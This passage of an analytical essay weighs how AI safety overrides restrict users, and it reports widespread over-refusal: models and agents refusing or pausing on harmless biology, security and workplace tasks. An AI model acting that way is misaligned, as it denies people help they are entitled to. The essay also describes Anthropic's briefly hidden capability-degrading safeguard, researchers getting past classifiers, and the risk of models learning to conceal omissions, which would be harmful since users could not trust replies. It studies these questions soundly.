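| Full answer, including a dangerous part | 90% | 0% |
| Flat refusal | 9% | 90% |
| Useful answer without the dangerous part | 1% | 10% |

The filter has made the smallest possible change, a shift of 2.3, but nine in ten users get a refusal. Almost any user would prefer always getting the useful answer, even though that would be a shift of 4.6, twice as large. The measure depends on what the model was likely to write, which may not match what the user loses. It is more useful for checking that a new safety filter leaves harmless requests alone, since the shift for those requests should be close to zero.

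### One reply for everyone who asks

A filter also needs a way to tell which actions are harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* defines harm by outcomes instead of words. For example, a shopping assistant fails if it lets the user's bank balance fall below a month's living costs, whatever it wrote along the way. Software can check a bank balance, but it can't check what someone will do after learning how to open a door lock without its key.

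Whether answering the lock question leads to harm depends on who is asking. Most people who ask have locked themselves out or are curious, but a few want to get into someone else's home. According to the paper, one set of observations can fit several real situations, and a strict filter would then require all of them to be free of harm. Such a filter would allow the assistant only to refuse the lock question, because the person asking might always be a burglar.

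If two people send the same words and the assistant knows nothing else about them, it can't treat them differently, so any reply is a policy for everyone who sends those words. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the lock and 10 of them mean harm. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Policy | Honest users refused | Dishonest users helped |
|---|---|---|
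| Answer everyone | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse whoever the detector flags | about 100 | about 0.1 |
| Refuse everyone | 9,990 | 0 |

About ten in every eleven people the detector blocks are honest, even though it seems excellent, because honest people far outnumber dishonest ones. The detector also needs information beyond the wording of the question, such as earlier messages. Without it, the developer has to give everyone who asks the same response, whether that is a full answer, a partial answer, or a refusal.

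The rules for comparing overrides give very different results here. Strict equality, which accepts a gentler measure only if it works at least as well, requires refusing everyone, because the detector misses 0.1 burglars on average. Another rule weighs the harm of refusing honest users against the harm of helping dishonest ones. If each honest user refused counts as one unit of harm, the detector is worth using when helping a dishonest user does more than about 10 units, and refusing everyone is better only above roughly 99,000.

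A burglary could easily be ten times as bad as a wait for a locksmith, but these figures assume that a refused burglar gives up. If only one in ten does, because the rest find a video, a burglary has to be about 100 times as bad as the wait for the detector to be worthwhile. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, even the 99,000 figure is low, and refusing everyone may be right although nearly everyone who asks is a student or just curious.

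The 100 honest users who are refused an answer about locks also have a stronger complaint than the driver whose car brakes for a pedestrian, because they weren't going to hurt anybody. They are more like healthy people in a quarantine, who are confined because officials can't tell them apart from the infected.

Users can try to distinguish themselves from others by explaining who they are. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who says she is a nurse and will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses. The model can't verify this, and if people at risk of harming themselves are just as willing to make the same claim, it is no evidence either way. Askell and colleagues still think the model should answer, with appropriate care, provided the business deploying it has given no instructions and nothing else makes the claim implausible.

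Askell and colleagues base their reasoning partly on who is likely to be writing. When the model runs without instructions from a business, the user is probably a developer trying it out and is unlikely to be vulnerable. The same message in a crisis support app would come from a very different group of people. Askell and colleagues also want the model to be more cautious about claims that would unlock something than about requests to be more careful. This makes sense because a false claim that unlocks something can get someone hurt, while a request for more care mostly just gives the person who made it a less complete answer.

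### Harm spread over several requests

A series of requests can be harmful even if each one is acceptable on its own. For example, a shopping assistant could buy twenty things that its user can afford individually but that together leave him unable to pay his rent. *From Refusal to Recovery* deals with this by letting the guardrail use the history of what the assistant has seen and done, and by measuring the user's bank balance, which reflects all the purchases so far.

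A developer can't keep a reliable total of the information a user has gathered for a harmful task, because the user can ask for parts of it in separate conversations or get some of them elsewhere. To detect requests split across conversations, the developer would have to keep records of what people ask and compare them, which would reduce the privacy of every honest user. Judging each message alone avoids the record-keeping, but the developer may then have to refuse harmless-looking questions early, much as the supervisor in the workshop forbids the machine to start a part because the tray is already full. Counting refusals would miss the loss of privacy in the first case and make the early refusals look pointless in the second.

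### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's rules come closest to the legal standard of least restrictive means, though OpenAI applies that standard to its rulebook rather than to each reply. The 2025 version gives every rule a level of authority. Only OpenAI can set the top-level rules, called root rules, and it says it imposes them only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. To avoid being paternalistic, it puts as many rules as possible at the bottom level, where users can change them without mentioning them. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate also permits it to swear.

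The fixed prohibitions in the 2025 version cover the gravest harms, including biological and nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance. For other harmful instructions, the model may refuse or give a kind of partial answer called a "safe completion". But the 2025 version also includes a commitment that ChatGPT users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. An assistant that simply refused to talk to the father about the painkiller would arguably break that commitment.

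In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the rules in its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, harm minimisation, as both respecting firm boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

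Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged. But OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the top level to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters a good deal for restraint, because deciding how to limit a request is hard only when the request isn't obviously harmless or obviously monstrous.

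OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason not to leave all this to the model. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for an enormous number of people. A published list at least lets outsiders see what the company has decided and argue with it. But some entries, such as the 2025 ban on using models for "undermining human autonomy", need a lot of interpretation, so the list still leaves some decisions to the company's judgement.

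Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. They would use rules where mistakes are very costly, where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Elsewhere, they worry that rules could backfire. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training works and describe no experiment that tests it.

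The examples of instructions from businesses show how the limit gets stricter as the possible harm grows. The model should follow an instruction to avoid emotionally difficult topics. It needs more context before it follows one to discuss how to get illegal drugs and firearms. It should never produce sexual material involving minors, even for a company that says it needs the material to train software that detects such abuse. The company might be telling the truth, in which case the prohibition would block an honest request. The argument for accepting this is the same as in the lock example, though the harm here is far worse. If the model accepted this explanation from one company, anyone else could get the material by repeating it.

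Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as setting behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code bans certain actions and that Microsoft wants feedback. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), it is 37 pages long and should guide the company's models from 2027.

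One of OpenAI's additions in 2026 conflicts with minimal deviation. Mowshowitz notes that it prohibits the model from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Without this rule, a model that looked for the permitted action closest to the forbidden one might find a detour that achieves the same forbidden result. The drawback is that some tasks will fail even though a harmless detour existed, and a user who only wanted a file converted may reasonably resent this. The rule still seems justified when the model can't tell a harmless detour from a harmful one.

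Both OpenAI and Anthropic are much more relaxed about restrictions that other businesses add. Askell and colleagues want the model to follow an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather, because it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. OpenAI's 2025 rules give developers broad latitude, on the expectation that overly restrictive developers will lose customers. Competition may protect someone choosing between chat apps, but it does little for an employee or pupil who has to use whatever their employer or school has bought.

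Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found significant and consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. The main analysis used each developer's own model as the judge, so the gaps don't come only from using one company's model to judge compliance with another company's rules. Developers have released newer models since then, but Constantin reports that OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always follow theirs.

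## Refusals, partial answers and redirection compared

When a developer's rules keep a model from answering in full, the model can refuse, give a partial answer or redirect the user. These replies withhold very different amounts of help, but many tests of AI models record only whether the model refused.

### From full answer to bare refusal

Suppose a tenant who has locked himself out asks an assistant how to open the lock without a key. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, distinguish five types of reply, which here might be:

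| Reply | What the tenant gets | What he loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Instructions for opening his type of lock | Nothing |
| Partial answer | An account of how such locks work and how locksmiths open them, without the steps | The ability to do it himself |
| Redirection | A refusal, with advice on finding an honest locksmith | The information he asked for |
| Explained refusal | A refusal and the reason for it | The information and any other help |
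| Bare refusal | A refusal | The information, any other help and the reason |

This order is only rough, because the value of a reply depends on why the user asked. The tenant wants to get indoors, so he may prefer advice on locksmiths to a general account of locks. A hobbyist asking the same question would prefer the general account. How much a refusal harms the user also depends on what the user can do next. A person can ask someone else, but Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, point out that when a model runs one step of an automated research project, a refusal stops the whole project.

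A refusal may also condemn the user's request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and examined how they refused. The models called the request harmful, illegal or unethical in 70% of refusals, cited their own rules in 6% and gave no reason in 23%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in at most 4%. About 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide or self-harm condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

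Li and colleagues did not ask users how this felt. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes earlier findings on refusals as mixed, but cites a study by Pasch in which users rated ethical refusals substantially lower than ordinary replies.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

An assistant that can't tell whether a request comes from a tenant or a burglar has to give both the same reply. Refusal training, the older method, teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer in full or refuse, so its response depends heavily on how the request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. o3 gave the figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they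 asked for the same information more bluntly.

OpenAI's public account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, notes that the user might be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, therefore scores what the model writes rather than what the user seems to want.

GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question sounded like engineering. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit calculation with the numbers left blank. A licensed technician could get the numbers from the data sheet and lose only some time, but someone with bad intentions might do the same. The reply is closer to a redirection than a partial answer because it opens by declining and completes no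 part of the calculation.

Engineers first give a reasoning model a prompt together with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of content, such as privacy or wrongdoing. The model uses the policy to choose among a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Another model discards any unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and train the new model on them, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

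In the second stage, the new model writes replies of its own, and two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A severe violation of the policy has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but earns little because it is hardly any help. Some invented scores show how the product works in between:

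| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with the dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly full answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General guidance with nothing the policy forbids | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The borderline answer gets the highest reward here because the reward weighs minor policy violations against usefulness and falls to zero only for severe ones. Policy is therefore not a fixed limit, as the safety condition is in a minimal-deviation filter, although OpenAI describes the method as maximising helpfulness within the limits of its policy.

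A reply gets a high helpfulness score if it does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's underlying goals and well-being in another way. This encourages models to write better refusals. It also means that one number measures both how well the reply fulfills the request and how well it serves the model's guess at the request's purpose, so a reply that withholds everything the user asked for can still score well.

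OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. Its models used to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy forbids replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may describe commonly known car theft methods in broad terms. A model should still refuse when the user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the user asks only for general information that the policy otherwise allows.

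### Safe completion against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, chosen because they raised safety questions. In a controlled experiment, they trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which is a more realistic test but less informative because the two models differ in many other ways.

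In the controlled experiment, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts (those that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) and left it about the same on the rest. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on every kind of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

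The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues used a four-point scale on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety education scores 2, so a model that adds advice to its refusals will almost automatically score higher. In the controlled experiment, the largest gain, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts, where it is least clear that the user should get help. The gain was much smaller for honest users with ambiguous requests. The researchers also averaged helpfulness over safe replies only, so the two models' averages do not cover exactly the same prompts.

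Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave better evidence. They compared the matching models' replies to prompts about illegal behaviour, and found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87% of the other's. By these reviewers' standards, safe completion was a less restrictive means that worked at least as well on these prompts. However, the reviewers had not needed the answers, so they may have underestimated the importance of what a partial answer leaves out.

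### What users prefer

Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to play the part of the user. Each person sent two prepared questions to each of four chatbots, which gives 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a harmless or malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The participants then rated each reply on seven-point scales such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

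Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer, and bare refusals scored worst. Partial answers lowered ratings less than half as much as bare refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between. Explained refusals scored slightly higher than redirections, mainly because people found them more transparent.

The user's motive had almost no effect by itself. Whether the reply matched the person's expectations mattered most. Motive mattered a little in combination with the type of reply, because people playing malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than people playing harmless ones. Participants playing malicious users also liked full answers best. Satisfaction therefore can't measure safety, and a company that trained its models only to please users would teach them to help with harmful requests too. The type of reply also influenced what people thought the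 model should have done.

The result for partial answers also needs caution because the ones in this study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Some participants may have liked them because they didn't notice the override. An answer that disclosed it was partial might score lower, though whether assistants should disclose this is a separate question. The participants were also acting, and nobody was really locked out or worried about a child.

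Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they rarely gave partial answers by default, using them less than other ways of holding back. The reward models that developers use in training often ranked partial answers last, which helps explain why OpenAI changed the reward to get more of them.

### Why refusal rates mislead

By May 2026, partial answers were more common, at least in biology. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. Judges classed 52.8% of the replies as full answers, 15.8% as partial answers and 29.1% as direct refusals. The rest deflected the question or failed to respond.

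The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task with a different target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, or one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. A model that judged risk well would refuse more often as the danger rose. One way to measure this is Youden's J, the share of the most dangerous (dual-use) prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones. The table gives it in percentage points:

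| Model | Refused overall | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |

Kimi K2.6's refusal rate makes it look the safest only because it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 refused half as often and was far better at telling harmless prompts from the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, 21 of them harmless, and answered none that Opus 4.6 usually refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so on this test the newer model restricts users more without protecting anyone better. It might still be harder to trick, which the benchmark didn't test. Nearly all the Claude refusals cited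 safety policy in similar terms, and Weidener and colleagues suspect they came from a filter around the model more than from case-by-case judgement. Instead of refusing, such a filter could send flagged requests to a less capable model, which is known as fallback.

Youden's J is also flawed because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though those prompts described legitimate research. A model therefore gains credit for refusing to help a scientific team working on a toxin. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores badly partly for this reason. It gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and it refused 96% of the time on a separate set of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. This combination might be what safe completion aims for. But nobody checked whether Gemini left out the dangerous details or only harmless ones, so its partial answers may not have prevented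 any harm.

*RefusalBench* seems to conflict with *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which found in July that most of 52 models answered more than 98% of harmless biology prompts. This is partly because a few models account for most of the needless refusals. In *RefusalBench*, 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the harmless prompts. Also, many of *BioTIER*'s harmless questions are about concepts, whereas *RefusalBench* asks for working designs. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless design tasks but hardly any of *BioTIER*'s harmless questions.

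The two teams also count partial answers differently. Marshall and colleagues count a reply as an answer if it gives even part of the substance the user asked for, and as a refusal if it offers only general or related information. GPT-5's reply about fireworks would be a refusal by that rule, although OpenAI presents it as an example of a better way to help.

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model in *RefusalBench*, yet it refused fewer than 30% of the 398 dangerous prompts in *BioTIER*. Neither paper explains the difference. The instructions that accompany a prompt could be one cause, since Weidener and colleagues found that rewording them moved the refusal rates of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 percentage points. Models also change without notice. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro within weeks, its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from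 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones had barely changed. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model stricter on dangerous prompts without making it stricter on harmless ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of dangerous prompts than any other model in *BioTIER*, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions on risky subjects. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts on at least some attempts, so a user Claude refuses can often get a reply elsewhere. *BioTIER* did not check whether those replies were accurate enough to be useful. If they were, Claude's refusals prevent less harm than its score suggests, while honest users who trust only Claude still go without the answers it wrongly withholds.

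Newer models show the same problem in computer security. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on analysing software flaws, demonstrating them and writing code to exploit them. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request, so a test of dangerous requests alone would rank them equal. But they answered between 37.6% and 72.4% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering all but five of the requests for analysis and refusing everything else. A rule that allowed every analysis request and refused all others would have done slightly better. All five models refused 157 requests for demonstrations that the benchmark rated lower-risk, which security staff might want for checking their own systems.

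### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent can send emails, change code or make payments, so holding back means leaving a task undone. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models from several developers, in 30 configurations, descriptions of 106 workplace decisions. Going ahead was right in 56 cases and holding back in 50. The models held back on 28.1% of the occasions when they should have gone ahead, and went ahead on 1.0% of those when they should have held back.

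Many of the cases resemble well-known scandals. In one, an agent must decide whether to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 configurations correctly did not send them. In the matching case, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm that the debt, legal basis and procedure are in order, but 24 of the 30 still did not send it. All 30 also blocked an increase in a customer's credit limit even though it had passed the required fairness checks. The models seem to react to the resemblance and give too little weight to the evidence that the risk has gone.

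These errors are often milder than a chatbot's refusal, because Serdar and Mertayak count asking for approval as holding back. A question that takes ten seconds to answer is a small override, but an agent that asks dozens of times a day interrupts its user often. The exact rates are uncertain. When the researchers replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other people, the rate of wrongly holding back rose to 41.1% and the rate of wrongly going ahead fell to 0.4%. Serdar and Mertayak also didn't check whether the cases where the agent should go ahead were harder to judge than the others.

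The benchmark offers nearly as many chances to act wrongly as to pause needlessly, but real work doesn't. Serdar and Mertayak cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. If 93% of an agent's proposed actions were acceptable, the benchmark's error rates would mean about 261 needless pauses and 0.7 wrong actions per 1,000 proposed actions. The two kinds of error would do equal total harm if a wrong action were about 370 times as bad as a needless pause. Deleting a company's database is easily that much worse than asking a question, but saving a draft in the wrong folder isn't. Everyday tasks should produce fewer needless pauses than these figures imply, because Serdar and Mertayak chose many cases because they looked risky. Still, an agent should probably require much stronger evidence before an action that nobody can undo than before one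 that takes a minute to reverse.

### How refusals in training spread

Some needless refusals may come from the wording of the training examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, noticed that most refusal examples start with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give a reason. They trained small open models on the same 256 harmful requests, answered with the stock sentence, the reason, or both, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

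Kim and Kim then tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. In one such test, a version of Llama trained on both the stock sentence and the reasons answered 39% of the questions, and a version trained on reasons alone answered 71%. Training on reasons that named the particular request and its danger raised this to 80%. The stock sentence seems to teach a model to associate refusing with alarming words. When they added it only to examples that contained the word "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, rather than 88%.

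Removing the stock sentence had little effect on safety. Llama complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests either way, and its compliance on another set rose from 2% to 6%. On requests written to trick the model, training on reasons alone worked about as well as training on both parts. A standard requiring strictly equal safety would reject this method because of the four-point rise. That seems too strict for most kinds of harm, given that the model also answers 32 percentage points more of the harmless questions.

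Kim and Kim used small models and little training data, so the effect may be weaker in commercial models, which go through much more safety training. Training a model only on reasons, as they did, also has a drawback for users, because the model may explain why something is dangerous without saying plainly that it is declining to help.

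## Telling users about an override and letting them contest it

An AI assistant can hold back without the user noticing, whereas a driver feels the car brake and a user can read a refusal. Suppose an engineer asks for help with a slow program, and a safeguard wrongly flags the request as forbidden and makes the answer deliberately mediocre. If he doesn't notice, he will report no loss of control. The mediocre answer may also be closer to the full answer than a refusal would be. The hidden override then looks less intrusive than an open one, both in users' reports and in how much it changes the answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard of this kind.

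### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Vetted partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to copy a model by training another on its outputs). In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and that users would know whenever this happened.

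Under a fourth safeguard, for work on building the most advanced language models, Fable 5 would instead still answer requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective in ways the user would not see, for example by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of this safeguard from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping rival developers who might not have equivalent safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models.

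Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had said it would make the safeguard visible. The version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) revised on 11 June describes a fallback to an Opus model, as for the other safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that it had hidden the safeguard so it could target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, and that it now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

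Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Disclosing the restriction doesn't resolve either complaint, but people can only argue about a limit they know exists. Disclosure matters more when the company imposing a limit benefits from it commercially, because outsiders can't check whether the company has broadened a hidden limit for its own benefit.

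### What the user loses by not knowing

An engineer who is told that his request fell back to Opus 4.8 still gets less than Fable 5's best answer, but he can send the question to another company's model, ask a colleague or complain. If nobody tells him, he may spend a week building on bad advice. A hidden override therefore deprives him of help he could have got elsewhere, as well as Fable 5's best answer.

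Hiding a safeguard also affects users whose answers it didn't weaken. Once users knew about the hidden safeguard, an engineer who got a poor answer about training a model could not tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task, the question was unclear, or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Anthropic's estimate of how many requests the safeguard would affect doesn't account for this uncertainty.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it is dishonest to pass off a watered-down answer as a full one. It also asks the model to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look elsewhere. The hidden safeguard was Anthropic's choice rather than the model's, but the user was in the same position either way.

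The least restrictive means test doesn't necessarily rule out a hidden override. If secrecy makes a safeguard more effective, the hidden version would pass in a court that required alternatives to be equally effective. The court could then reject it only at the final weighing of benefits against harms. Childress and colleagues' conditions for public health address secrecy more directly, because they require officials to explain an infringement to the people it affects. A paragraph in a 319-page document, with no notice when the safeguard acts, hardly meets that condition.

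### The case for secrecy

There is a serious security argument for hiding a safeguard. An attacker who sees that a classifier has blocked him can reword the request and try again, learning a little more each time about what gets through. To withstand this, the developer must block many requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these the "safety margin" and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker doesn't know when he has failed, so the developer can use a smaller margin and affect fewer honest users.

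People do probe visible safeguards. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably prevented little harm.

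A hidden safeguard may therefore affect fewer honest people but harm each of them more. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 100 people, who each lose ten minutes finding help elsewhere. A hidden one wrongly flags only 10, but each loses two eight-hour days to a bad answer. People lose about 17 hours in total with the visible safeguard and 160 with the hidden one. The hidden one would waste less time overall only if each person lost less than 100 minutes. That might be true for someone asking a quick factual question, but probably not for someone designing a system to train an AI model.

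Secrecy is also weaker protection against a determined attacker, who can ask several models the same question and compare the answers. This takes more work than reading a notice, so secrecy would still slow the attacker down. An honest user who suspects nothing has no reason to compare answers.

Developers can discourage probing in other ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests even when it blocks them before any reply, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. The company also keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Both measures also burden honest users, who may pay for a request that was blocked by mistake or give up some privacy. But they know this and can decide whether to use the model anyway.

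In this case, secrecy mainly saved time. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust, which takes time to get right. It could instead have released the model later or accepted more false positives, and when it switched to a visible fallback, it warned users to expect more of these. The argument for secrecy would be stronger if no visible safeguard could work. Even then, a developer could often tell users when it has withheld something while keeping its detection method secret.

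### Partial answers that don't mention the gap

Partial answers can also hide an override, as the deliberately vague ones in Zheng and colleagues' study did. Suppose a woman asks which common medicines are dangerous to take with her father's blood thinner. The assistant leaves one out because its safety rules restrict information about that drug, and she assumes the list is complete. A refusal would have sent her to a pharmacist, so the partial answer could leave her father in more danger even though it gives her more information.

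The assistant could prevent this by telling her that the list is incomplete and that she should check it with a pharmacist. Admitting to a gap can sometimes help dangerous users. For example, naming the exact step missing from weapon instructions could show an attacker which step matters most. The assistant can avoid this by saying only that it has left out practical details. A burglar who asked how to open a lock learns nothing from such a notice, because he can already see that the steps are missing.

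Developers may still be tempted to leave out the notice if it lowers users' ratings, and a model trained on those ratings could learn to hide the fact that it withheld something. To counter this, a developer could have someone who knows what was withheld check whether the answer mentions the omission.

### When the notice doesn't reach the user

In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. But the classifiers also check files, web pages and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A user who knows only that the model switched may be unable to tell why.

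People who use Claude through another company's software may not see any notice of an override. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that a blocked request normally comes back with a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, but a developer can have Opus answer automatically instead. If the classifier acts before any of the reply has appeared, the user sees only Opus's reply, and only the usage record at the end shows the switch. Users then learn of the switch only if the developer checks that record and tells them.

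The switch can also last longer than necessary. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, even if later questions are harmless. This is the default because the flagged request stays in the conversation and could trigger another fallback. American hospital rules, by contrast, require staff to end a restraint at the earliest possible time. The apps could shorten the override by offering to remove the flagged message and return to Fable 5.

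### How often the safeguards acted

Users complained about false positives from the start. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic published several figures about its safeguards, but they measure different things:

| Published figure | What it measures |
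|---|---|
| About 0.03% of traffic | Expected reach of the original hidden safeguard for AI development |
| Less than 5% of sessions | Sessions at launch with a visible fallback for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation |
| 20.9% of trials | Fallbacks in one test of coding tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| About 85% fewer | Drop in biology fallbacks after the August update |
| About 60% fewer | Drop in cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Fable 5.1 |

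The first two figures don't show how much narrower the hidden safeguard was than the visible ones, because they cover different subjects and a share of sessions isn't comparable with a share of traffic when a session can contain many requests. None of the figures gives the share of flagged requests that were harmless, so none is an error rate.

Averages also don't show who is affected. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could get a fallback every day while a novelist never got one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the block as a way to release the model to everyone else without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary block, since biologists still had Opus and wouldn't have had Fable 5 during a delay either.

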